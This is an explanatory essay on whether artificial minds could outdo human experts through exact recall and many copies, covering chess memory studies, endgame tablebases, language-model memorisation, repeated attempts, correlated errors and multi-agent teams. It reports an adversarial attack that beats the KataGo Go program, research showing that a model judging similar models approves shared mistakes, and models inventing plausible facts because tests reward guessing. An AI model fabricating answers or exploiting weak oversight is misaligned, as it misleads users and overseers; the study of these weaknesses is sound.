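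Companies also tend to become less profitable per employee as they grow, according to the physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who examined data on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies. They found that cities, by contrast, become more productive per person as they grow. Copies that have the same goals and share thoughts directly might avoid some of the problems that slow down large companies, but nobody has run a company of copies to find out.

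Bach may still be right about who would hold the power, but a firm can remain powerful after replacing its human experts with copies of an artificial one. His claim is a better reason to doubt that machines would overpower institutions than to think that human surgeons or engineers would keep up with the machines.

In 2010, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov wrote about a freestyle chess tournament, in which players could consult computers. He said that a weak player with a machine and a better process beat both a strong computer on its own and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. On this view, people can use a machine to make up for their limits in memory and calculation, and the skill lies in knowing when to trust it and what to ask it next.

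If this is true in general, an expert can compete without memory implants or copies, given good tools and good habits for using them. But if people can describe a good way of consulting a chess program, they can write it down as another program, which would apply it without getting tired and could run on any number of computers. Humans would keep contributing only as long as they added something that nobody could write down or train into a machine.

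In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that language models are best understood as a cultural and social technology rather than as minds. They say the models let people use information that others have accumulated, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies do. A library contains far more facts than any historian, but that doesn't make it a better historian. In the same way, a model's enormous store of knowledge would be an advantage for the people who consult it.

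This account fits a model that a student uses to summarise a debate about the causes of the First World War, because the summary draws on what many historians have written and the student decides what to do with it. It fits less well when a model carries out a long task on its own, checks the results and changes its approach, since the model is then doing some of the historian's work. A chess program that learns by playing against itself is even less like a library, because nobody supplied its knowledge beforehand. As a system learns more from its own actions, less of its knowledge consists of what people have already written.

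### Where the disagreement is about facts

Some of this disagreement is about words, such as whether a company is a mind or a language model is a technology. The rest depends on facts that experiments and experience could settle:

- **Recall.** Experts may make mistakes because they can't remember enough. If so, exact recall would help them a lot, but it would help much less if they already know the relevant facts and fail to see that they matter.
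- **Copies.** A thousand copies may find answers that one copy would miss. They may also make the same mistakes, because they all learned the same things.
- **Sharing.** Minds that exchange internal states or changes to their weights may pass on skills that are hard to put into words. If written notes carry nearly everything useful, though, people and machines can both share that way.
- **Combination with tools.** A mind with built-in calculation may do much better than a person using the same program on a screen. There may also be some tasks where the person still adds something that the program lacks.
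- **Reach beyond games.** Chess has fixed rules and quick results, and it left a lot of room above the best human players. Medicine, management and politics may have less room, or may take so long to give feedback that extra memory and extra copies are of little use.

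## Does exact recall make a better expert?

Chess is a good test of whether forgetting holds experts back, because psychologists have measured what strong players remember, and chess programs have had complete records of some parts of the game for decades.

### What chess masters remember

Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, report that his masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, while players below master level did much worse. De Groot found no such gap in how players thought about their moves. Masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer.

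One possible explanation is that chess masters have better memories than other people. William Chase and Herbert Simon tested this with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, rebuilt as much of it as they could on an empty board, and then tried again until the copy was perfect. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. With only 12 to 15 pieces on the board, the scores were closer, at about eight, seven and four.

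The researchers then scattered the pieces from game positions over the board at random. The master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. If the master had simply had a better memory, he should have remembered the scattered pieces better too.

The experiment had only one person at each level, and the master scored well below de Groot's masters. Chase and Simon blamed their choice of positions, some of which came from weaker players' games or from the middle of an exchange of pieces. When they tried nine calmer positions from master games, the master's score rose from 62 to 81 percent and the beginner's from 18 to 33 percent. The new positions were therefore probably easier for everyone, not only for someone who had seen many like them.

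Chase and Simon explained the master's performance by chunking. If he can hold only about five items in mind but remembers 20 pieces, each item must stand for four or five pieces. Where a beginner sees a king behind three pawns with a rook beside it as five separate pieces, a master sees one familiar pattern.

To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they also asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view. Players usually paused for less than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance, and paused longer when they had to look back. The researchers therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory test as a boundary between chunks. They proposed that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, which leads to the full pattern in long-term memory. Similarly, a shopper can remember "things for pancakes" as one item and recall flour, eggs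 and milk at the shop.

*Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, which compared a computer simulation with human players, supports the usual estimate that a master needs about 50,000 of these patterns. Players also remembered mirror images of positions less well than the originals, which suggests that each pattern is a particular group of pieces on particular squares.

Experts can keep a small advantage even when the material is random, although textbooks went on to report that they lose it entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments that showed chess players random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's own study. An extra 400 Elo points went with recalling about one more piece from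 random positions, compared with about five more from game positions.

The same pattern appears outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, gathered 55 experiments in fields including music, programming and sport. Experts remembered random material better in 49 of them. Where the studies gave enough data, the correlation between skill and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. The most likely explanation is that a few familiar patterns turn up by chance even in a random arrangement, and people who know more patterns notice more of them.

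Experts therefore have remarkable memories, but mainly for the patterns of their own field, which they learn through practice. They also don't rely on looking up past cases in memory. Chase and Simon's master recognised the actual game in four of the nine later positions, always within a second, but he recalled those positions hardly better than the others, at 83 percent against 79.

A chess player can see the board during a game, so he does not have to remember where the pieces are. The memory test reveals the patterns that help him see good moves, and a photographic memory of the board would not give a beginner those patterns.

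### Why working memory is not computer storage

Computer storage keeps items without relating them to one another. A spreadsheet can hold a million payments, but two that contradict each other go unnoticed until someone writes a formula to compare them. People compare things in working memory, so its limit restricts how many they can consider together.

The number of possible interactions between factors grows much faster than the number of factors. Three factors can interact in three pairs, ten in 45 and a hundred in 4,950. A computer can easily store a hundred factors, but working out which of the 4,950 pairs matter is hard.

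Sotala reports that Klein thought a person's mental simulation could handle only about three factors and six steps. Someone planning how to move a piano out of a third-floor flat can consider its weight, the width of the stairs and the number of helpers, and follow it through about six stages to the van. Most people would need a pen and paper to include the rain, a loose banister and the neighbour's parked car as well.

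Experts partly get around the limit on working memory by fitting more information into each item they hold in mind. A removal firm's foreman sees a heavy object on a narrow turn as one familiar problem with a usual solution, so he has room to think about the banister. A larger working memory would therefore help experts least with the cases they know best. It would help more with material that has no familiar patterns, such as a new tax law with 40 clauses that refer to one another, because an experienced accountant reading it for the first time is closer to a chess master looking at a random board.

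### Whether a better memory is enough

People with highly superior autobiographical memory have something like a perfect memory for their own lives. They can say what they did, and often what was on the news, on almost any date since childhood. They are not especially good at memorising lists of words, and they are not known for exceptional careers. Their memory is also less exact than it seems: experimenters have given them false memories, much as they have with other people.

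Strong chess players usually have ordinary general memories. Gobet and Simon describe tests that Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik gave to top masters in 1927, which included remembering patterns on eight-by-eight grids. The masters beat a control group only when the material came from chess. There are exceptions, including a man known as VP, who was both a strong player and a professional-level memoriser, but chess skill does not seem to require such a memory.

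Working memory seems more likely than exact recall to matter. In small studies, child prodigies in fields such as music and mathematics tended to score extremely high on tests of it. But prodigies' brains also use working memory well, and researchers chose these children because they had already succeeded, so the studies cannot show how many children with equally good working memories never became prodigies. At most, they suggest that holding more in mind helps someone learn a field quickly.

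According to Sotala, the best participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest, had no special expertise on most of its questions, which covered subjects such as North Korean missiles and Greek membership of the EU. Yet they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. They also reportedly beat intelligence analysts who could read secret material, although that claim comes from an unnamed participant and the agencies have never confirmed it. The forecasters could look up the facts they needed, and their advantage was in judging which facts mattered.

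A stronger objection is that remembering everything could make judgement worse. In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017), the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argue that memory exists to help an animal make good decisions, not to preserve the past exactly. In their view, forgetting helps by clearing out information that has become false and by stopping the animal from relying too heavily on the details of particular events.

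Suppose a shopkeeper remembers that she sold 30 umbrellas on 14 May last year. If she orders 30 for the same date this year, she treats one wet day as a rule. She would do better to remember only that May is usually fairly dry and that she sells about five umbrellas a day. An exact memory gives her more opportunities to make this mistake, which statisticians call overfitting. It means matching past cases too closely to predict new ones well.

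The forgetting argument is weaker against a machine, which does not have to use one memory for both jobs. It could keep every receipt in a file and base its orders on the average. Sotala similarly says there is no advantage in using more data than the right decision requires. Exact recall is harmless if something else decides what to recall, and the argument then depends on how good that selection is.

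### Endgame tablebases as perfect memory

Chess programs have a real example of perfect memory in the endgame tablebase, which records the result of every position with a small number of pieces, together with the number of moves to the win. Its entries are always correct unless there was an error in building it.

A programmer builds a tablebase backwards from the end of the game. The program lists every legal arrangement of a set of pieces, such as king and queen against king, with either side to move, and marks the checkmates. It then finds every position where the player to move can give checkmate, and marks it as a win in one. Next, it finds every position where every move leads to a win for the opponent, and marks it as a loss. It alternates between wins and losses until it can mark nothing more. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win.

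Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the tables for those positions must be built first. Each added piece can stand on about 60 empty squares, so the tables grow enormously. By 2013, researchers had complete tables for positions with up to seven pieces, including the two kings, out of the 32 on a full board.

Tablebases have overturned long-held expert judgements. For more than a century, players believed that a king and two bishops could not generally beat a king and knight if the defender reached a certain sheltered position in a corner. In 1983, the computer scientist Ken Thompson built the table for this ending, which showed that the bishops generally win. According to the programmer's note in Next Chess Move's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, White wins from the supposedly safe position in 45 moves. White needs several moves to force Black out of the corner, then has to play precisely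 to keep Black from setting up the same shelter in another one.

The longest wins in this ending take 66 moves. Under the rules of competitive chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of these wins are possible only without that rule.

*Rook versus Bishop* (Müller and Haworth, 2013) describes a position that Karsten Müller, a grandmaster who specialises in endgames, had misjudged. He had written many times that this position, with a rook against a bishop, was a fortress, meaning that the weaker side could hold out forever. The tablebases confirm that the rook wins if White exchanges a pair of pawns at the right moment, a plan that looks wrong because exchanging pawns usually helps the defender. The rook then chases the bishop around the board for dozens of moves. Chess programs of the time could not find the win without the tablebases.

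The same tables also show how well experts play without them. In a 1979 game, Jan Timman had to win a rook ending against Dragoljub Velimirović before the 50-move limit ran out. Over the next 35 moves, neither player gave away more than nine moves compared with perfect play. In 2011, Vasyl Ivanchuk defended a similar ending against Boris Gelfand and several times found the only move that saved the draw.

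Because the tables give each position's result under perfect play, researchers can use them to count human mistakes without relying on anyone's opinion. Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), using positions with few pieces from a large number of games. They recorded a blunder whenever a player made a move that worsened that result. The difficulty of the position, measured by the share of available moves that were blunders, predicted mistakes better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock.

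This is encouraging for a machine with exact recall, because people at every level fail on certain hard positions, while a program can look up any position in a tablebase equally easily. But tablebases probably improve a strong program's overall results only slightly, since most games are nearly decided before so few pieces remain, and the program can already play most simple endings well.

Rearranging the Elo formula shows what a small benefit is worth. If s is a player's expected score against an opponent, then

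rating lead = 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s))

Tablebases give a chess program a perfect memory of every position with seven pieces or fewer. If a program with tablebases played an otherwise identical copy without them, and they gained it an extra half-point in every 50 games, its expected score would rise from 0.50 to 0.51, a lead of about seven Elo points. That is less than a fiftieth of the 400-point lead at which the stronger player is expected to score 91 percent.

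A tablebase is perfect only for the positions it contains. If a position has even one more pawn than the tables cover, they contain nothing about it, and they record no reasons that a player could apply to it. Programs get around this by calculating ahead until they reach a position the tables do contain. Human experts use what they have learned from similar endings, which is less reliable but available for every position.

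Outside chess, few questions have a complete table of answers. A pharmacist's list of dangerous drug combinations and a schedule of import duties come close. Computers already store these exactly, so anyone with a computer can look them up. But most of an expert's work involves patients or shipments that do not quite match an entry.

### Opening books and Kramnik's match

Exact recall also helps at the start of a chess game, where the same positions recur. A program's opening book is a collection of early positions with recommended moves, which people compile from past games and analysis. As long as the position is in the book, the program plays the recommended move from memory instead of calculating one.

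An opening book, unlike a tablebase, contains analysts' opinions. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are already 400 positions after one move each, and nobody can follow them all to the end of the game. If an analyst has recommended a bad move, the program will repeat it. Grandmasters also memorise long openings, so the program's advantage is that it remembers more and never mixes up two similar lines.

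Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, played the program Deep Fritz in Bonn in 2006 on terms that reduced this advantage. While Fritz was playing from its opening book, Kramnik could see the book's moves on a screen, with statistics on their results in earlier games. He also received a copy of the program to practise against beforehand. The rules limited Fritz to five-piece tablebases, although six-piece ones were available.

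Fritz won the match 4–2, with two wins and four draws. Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate in one move, a mistake that had nothing to do with openings or tablebases. Six games against one opponent can't show how much the terms helped him, but sharing the program's memory was clearly not enough to make him the equal of Fritz, whose main strength was calculation.

### What language models recall

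Language models are much further from perfect memory than chess programs are. The text a large model learns from is far bigger than the model. If the model from earlier, whose 70 billion weights fill a 140-gigabyte file, had trained on 60 terabytes of text, the text would be more than 400 times the size of the file.

Only part of that file can store text, because the weights also have to hold the model's general skills. John Morris and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that models of this kind can memorise only a few bits per weight. At four bits, the 70 billion weights could hold about 35 gigabytes, roughly one part in 1,700 of the training text. They also found that models memorise until this capacity is full and then begin to learn general patterns instead, which fits Richards and Frankland's view that forgetting details helps a mind to generalise.

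With so little room, a model mainly keeps facts that appear often in its training data. It is more likely to retain the date of the French Revolution, which thousands of documents mention, than the opening date of a small town's library, which may appear on only one page.

The model can still produce a date for the library, because it writes by choosing likely words and a plausible year is a likely way to finish the sentence. Developers can train a model to say that it doesn't know, but many of the tests used to compare models give no marks for that answer. A model therefore scores better on average by guessing, as a student does in an exam with no penalty for mistakes. An invented date reads just like a remembered one, so the mistake is harder to notice than a missing date.

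Giving the model the document solves much of this problem. If the library's history is in the context window, a memory that people lack, the model can copy the date from it.

A model can still fail to use text that is in its context window. For each new word, it computes how relevant every earlier part of the text is, and other passages can draw weight away from the one that matters. Models tend to do well at finding one distinctive sentence in a long document, but worse when the answer depends on several passages that are far apart or when the document contains similar passages that are misleading. If a lawyer puts 300 pages of contracts into the window and asks whether any clause in one contract contradicts a clause in another, the model may miss a conflict even though it has every word of both clauses.

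This resembles the human working-memory limit more than a storage limit, because the model has all the text but has difficulty relating its parts. The resemblance is partial, since nobody can recite 300 pages, and a model can reread the text in sections or write a program to search it. A human lawyer would have to reread the same contracts too. Developers have also lengthened the windows and improved how well models use them.

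External files have a similar weakness. A search program can find any document in an archive, but something has to prompt the search. The commander at the highway sign never considered a plain rope, so he would not have searched an inventory for one. A machine could check the whole inventory every time, but it would have to consider hundreds of useless items.

### Learning on the job

Human experts improve as they work, but a language model in ordinary use does not, because its weights stay fixed. Within a few months, a new bookkeeper at a small company learns that one supplier often sends the same invoice twice, that the director wants figures in thousands, and that a certain kind of late payment usually means trouble. She forgets most of the invoices, but each one slightly improves her sense of what is normal.

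A model in the same job has an exact copy of every invoice in its context window, but its judgement doesn't change. Notes from earlier sessions work well for facts that are easy to state, such as the director's preference for figures in thousands, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, like those of the neonatal nurses.

A model that keeps every document instead of notes soon runs out of room. Suppose the company handles 200 documents a day at 500 words each. That makes 100,000 words a day, so a window of 700,000 words would be full after seven working days. To choose what to keep, the model would then have to predict which details will matter later, which the bookkeeper learns to do from experience.

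Developers can also train the model on the new material, which changes its weights. But a model has no separate place for each thing it has learned. The same weights that help it recognise a duplicate invoice may also help it write a letter or add up a column, so adjusting them for one purpose can damage another, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old material into the new training reduces the damage, but it makes each update slower and more expensive, and someone still has to check that the model has not lost anything important.

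People and present models therefore have nearly opposite strengths. The bookkeeper forgets the details of her cases but keeps the patterns, while the model keeps the details for as long as they fit in its context window and learns new patterns only when someone retrains it. The model's kind of memory is better for an afternoon's task that depends on many documents, but the bookkeeper's is better for a job that takes several years to get good at, unless the model's developers retrain it often enough on the right cases.

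An artificial mind that learned from every case and kept an exact record would have both kinds of memory. It could form a judgement from thousands of invoices, then go back to the originals to check whether it was right, which the bookkeeper cannot do with invoices she has forgotten. The chess evidence doesn't rule out such a mind, and the exact record would be the easier part to build.

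## Do many copies think better than one?

A bookkeeper who has spent ten years learning a company's habits takes her judgement with her when she retires, and her successor starts almost from the beginning. If an artificial mind had learned the same job, the company could load another copy and carry on. Each generation of human experts has to learn again, and the effort this takes has been rising.

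The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, measured the rise using more than two million American patents from 1975 to 1999. Over that period, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about two thirds of a year per decade. Solo inventors became about 6 percent less likely each decade to switch fields between consecutive patents. The age figure is the least reliable of the three, because Jones could find birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample.

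He attributes this to the growing body of knowledge, which Thorstad also mentions. People respond by studying longer and specialising, and specialists need colleagues. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and Stan Mazor developed it with him, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

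Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found the same trend among Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors. Those at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at its beginning, and they did not make up for the late start by producing more when older.

Copying would remove much of this burden. Developers still have to pay to train each new model, but only once, however many copies they run.

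### How many copies one training run buys

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. When training ends, the same chips can run copies:

copies = training compute / (length of the training run × compute per second for one copy)

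Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. If a run of that size lasted 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the hardware did about 5.8 × 10^19 calculations per second. If one copy needs 10^15 calculations per second, that hardware could run about 58,000 copies at once.

Only the size of the run comes from an estimate of a real model. The 100 days and the 10^15 are assumptions, and changing either one changes the answer proportionally. If the run lasted 300 days, the developer would have had a third as many chips and could run only about 19,000 copies. Epoch AI found that training times for leading models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, so longer runs are quite possible.

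The computing power needed to run a copy is even less certain. The assumed 10^15 operations per second is about the peak speed of one AI chip, which Epoch AI puts at 9.89 × 10^14 in its cost calculations. An instance runs on a few dozen chips, but those chips usually serve many conversations at once, so one chip's worth of computing per copy may still be reasonable. If every copy needed 30 chips to itself, there would be fewer than 2,000 copies instead of 58,000.

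Other assumptions give much larger numbers. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a hypothetical future system that takes 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 per second to run. The compute used to train it could run one copy for about 300 million years, compared with about 16,000 years in the Grok 4 example. The difference comes from a training run 2,000 times larger and copies that need a tenth as much compute to run.

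It is hard to say whether copies will become cheaper or more expensive to run. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if models perform better by using more compute while they answer, each copy needs more hardware, so a developer can run fewer of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the hardware available to run models grows about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would let the number of copies grow 25-fold every year. Both papers can be right, because a fixed level of ability gets cheaper while the best models use more compute.

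More chips also let a company both train a better model and run more copies of it. Epoch AI models an AI system's output as proportional to I × T^c, where T is the compute spent on training and I is the compute spent on running copies. The exponent c measures how well extra training can replace extra running, and Epoch AI's rough estimate is about 1. If c is 1 and a company doubles both T and I, it gets twice as many copies and each uses its compute twice as well, so output quadruples. A law firm that doubled its staff would gain far less unless the new lawyers were also better than the old ones.

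Epoch AI adds that the trade-off between training and running usually holds only over a few factors of ten. The model also assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work, but whether they do depends on the kind of work.

### Fifty tries at one problem

The simplest way to use copies is to give them all the same problem and keep any answer that works. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So

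chance that at least one try succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each copy independently has a 0.05 chance of solving a problem, there is a 0.92 chance that at least one of fifty copies will succeed. This is useful when the right answer is easy to recognise, as when someone tries a bunch of keys in a lock and one of them opens it. Fifty suggested diagnoses are much less useful to a patient, even if one is almost certainly right, because the doctor can't tell which to believe.

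In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues (2024) had one model try repeatedly to fix real faults in open-source software. It fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system, which used stronger models, fixed 43 percent. However, the researchers counted a fault as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer with a new fault would not have.

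The same study shows how much the benefit of extra attempts depends on being able to pick out the right answer. A small model's first 100 attempts included a right answer to 83 percent of a set of competition maths problems, and 10,000 attempts included one for 98 percent. But when the researchers tried to pick the right answer automatically, by majority vote or with another model that scored the attempts, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly by less than a percentage point, to about 41 percent.

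Later work improved the checking but didn't solve the problem. Some of the same researchers built a system that wrote its own tests and used them to choose among its attempts. Ehrlich, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) report in *CodeMonkeys* that the attempts included a correct fix for about 70 percent of the faults, and that the system chose a correct fix for 57 percent of all the faults.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) explains why extra attempts help less on a whole set of problems than the formula suggests. The formula works for each problem separately, but a few problems have a tiny p. Suppose half the problems have a p of 0.05 and half have a p of 0.0001. Fifty tries solve 92 percent of the first half and almost none of the second, or 46 percent overall. Putting the average p into the formula gives 72 percent.

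Developers now train models to do much of this trial and error themselves, trying an approach, checking it and starting again before they answer. Some systems also pursue several approaches in parallel. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini used this parallel method to solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These systems still need a way to check answers. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, repeated attempts can replace far more training when answers are easy to check than when they are hard to check.

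### A thousand copies of one opinion

For many questions, there is no way to test each possible answer, so people often ask several experts and average their answers. Suppose ten surveyors estimate the value of a house. If their mistakes are unrelated, some will guess too high and others too low, and the average will be better than a typical single estimate. If they all rely on sales figures from before a motorway opened next door, they will all guess too high, and averaging won't help.

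Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of N estimates is then as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of opinions = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, ten copies count as 2.7 independent opinions, a hundred as 3.26 and a thousand as 3.33. The number can never exceed 1/r, which is a little over 3.33 here. The formula is exact for averages of equally good, equally correlated estimates, but only a rough guide for votes on a fixed set of answers. The 0.3 is an illustration, because r varies with the kind of question.

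There is good evidence that r is well above zero, even for models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs were different.

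In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they improve, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. If a company uses one copy to check another's work, the checker may therefore approve a mistake that both would make.

Copies of a single model presumably have even more in common, since they share all their weights. Asking one model the same question a thousand times mostly shows how consistent its answers are.

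Human experts also make the same mistakes as one another. The six fire chiefs at the oil-tank fire did not know what to do, even together, because none of them had seen such a fire. But people train in different places and have different careers, so a hospital can often find a second doctor who learned from different patients. A company can get some of this benefit by combining different AI systems. In the *CodeMonkeys* study, choosing among fixes from several different systems solved 66 percent of the faults, more than the best of those systems solved alone.

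### The flaw that every copy shares

Go provides an extreme example of a shared mistake. KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained a second program only to beat it. The attacker trained against a version of KataGo that did not learn from its losses, and ended up winning more than 97 percent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

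Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go, but it beats KataGo with a trick. A player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023. A thousand copies of KataGo voting on each move would presumably have lost too, because every copy would have misjudged the ring. The attack also beat some other strong, separately trained Go programs, though less often.

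A human champion who lost to this trick would probably look out for it in the next game, but KataGo's developers had to retrain the program on positions like these. In principle, copying is then an advantage, because one successful repair can go to every copy overnight, whereas a doctor who learns to avoid a mistake corrects only herself. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) tried three kinds of defence, including a different neural network design, and newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with versions of the same trick.

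Without the trick, almost nobody could win a single game against KataGo. But strength in ordinary games can hide a weakness, and more copies multiply the damage if someone finds it. A thief who fools one human bank clerk gains one payment, but a thief who fools one copy of an AI clerk can use the same story on every other copy.

### When a team beats one worker

Copies can also divide a job among themselves, but Amdahl's law limits how much faster they finish. If nine tenths of the work can be divided, a hundred copies finish about 9.2 times as fast as one, and a thousand are only 8 percent faster than a hundred.

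Amdahl's rule leaves out the effort of co-ordination, which can make a team perform worse than a single worker. Yubin Kim, Ken Gu, Chanwoo Park and colleagues measured this effect in a Google study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared a single agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task. Teams and single agents had the same total amount of compute.

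On financial analysis, where one member could study revenue while another studied costs, a team with a central co-ordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task, each step changed what was possible next, so the work was hard to divide, and every team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Teams also helped little when a single agent already solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

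When agents on a team worked separately and nobody checked their results, errors multiplied about 17-fold compared with a single agent. A co-ordinator kept the increase to about fourfold. Part of the remaining increase comes from agents having to explain themselves to each other in words.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* had reported a bigger success in June 2025, with a lead agent and several helpers beating a single agent by about 90 percent on the company's own test of research questions. The agents together also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, so much of the gain may have come from using more text. The Google study ruled out that explanation for its own results by fixing the budget. The difference may not matter to a customer who has the money and wants the best answer, but it makes Anthropic's result weaker evidence that several minds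 think better than one.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes where a team of copies did well and where it got stuck. He had 16 copies of the company's model, Claude, write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a chip can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux, a widely used operating system.

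At first, the copies had hundreds of small tests to pass, so each could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task. Every copy hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 copies made no more progress than one. Carlini got them moving again by using an established compiler as a checker and to compile most of the files, so that each copy could look for faults in a different part.

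The team's compiler needed the established one for a small part of the start-up code, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Even so, the copies wrote the code. Carlini spent his time on the tests and on how the copies shared the work, which is close to what a manager of human programmers does.

### Saving, branching and undoing

An operator who has saved a snapshot of a copy can go back to it after a mistake, which can work much better than starting again. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a copy gets each step right with probability 0.8. It will complete all ten without a mistake about 11 percent of the time. Three full attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds to about 29 percent. If the operator instead checks each step and allows up to three tries from the last good snapshot, each step succeeds with probability 0.992, and the whole task succeeds about 92 percent of the time.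 Neither plan uses more than thirty steps. The calculation assumes that someone can spot a bad step straight away and that repeated tries do not fail for the same reason.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, extended the idea of restoring a rested emulated worker. An operator could start a fresh copy from her peak state for each short task and delete it afterwards. For a longer job, the operator could have the copy read everything it needed, then save it again. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for tasks shorter than about an hour.

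Current models do not get tired, but they have a similar problem. As a session goes on, the context window fills with abandoned ideas and old error messages, which can mislead the model. Users of coding agents often deal with this by starting a new session with a short summary of the work so far. This is close to Shulman's plan, except that the summary may leave out something important that a complete snapshot would keep.

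Snapshots could also make a mind easier to trust. An employer can interview a human guard for only a few hours, and the guard may change after years in the job. Shulman suggests testing one saved emulation exhaustively and then using only fresh copies of it, each for a short time, so that none develops different loyalties. Two countries could exchange arms inspectors who returned to an earlier state after each visit, forgetting any secrets they had seen. The Go example is a warning, because any flaw the tests miss in the saved version would be in every copy.

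Shulman's plan involves deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds. He expected it to work only with emulated people willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that if such minds have morally important lives, replacing them this quickly could mean a vast number of early deaths.

Restoring an earlier snapshot of an AI undoes changes to the AI, but not the effects of its actions. If an AI purchasing agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50, going back to yesterday's snapshot returns the agent to its state before the mistake, but the chairs are still on their way. Snapshots therefore help most with work that stays inside a computer until someone approves it, such as a draft contract or new software.

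### Copies at work in 2026

AI companies are among the heaviest users of copies. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

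If Claude had finished its quarter of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their usual speed, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's rule. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and because copies can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could also be smaller, because people have to check what the copies produce.

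Measures of progress across the industry do not show a sudden jump. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of what the best models can do. The top score rose from 150 in August 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 14 or 15. The index may be a poor measure of research speed, and if discoveries keep getting harder to make, as Thorstad argues, a steady pace may already require much more work. Still, if copies had made research several times faster, the effect on the index would probably be clearer.

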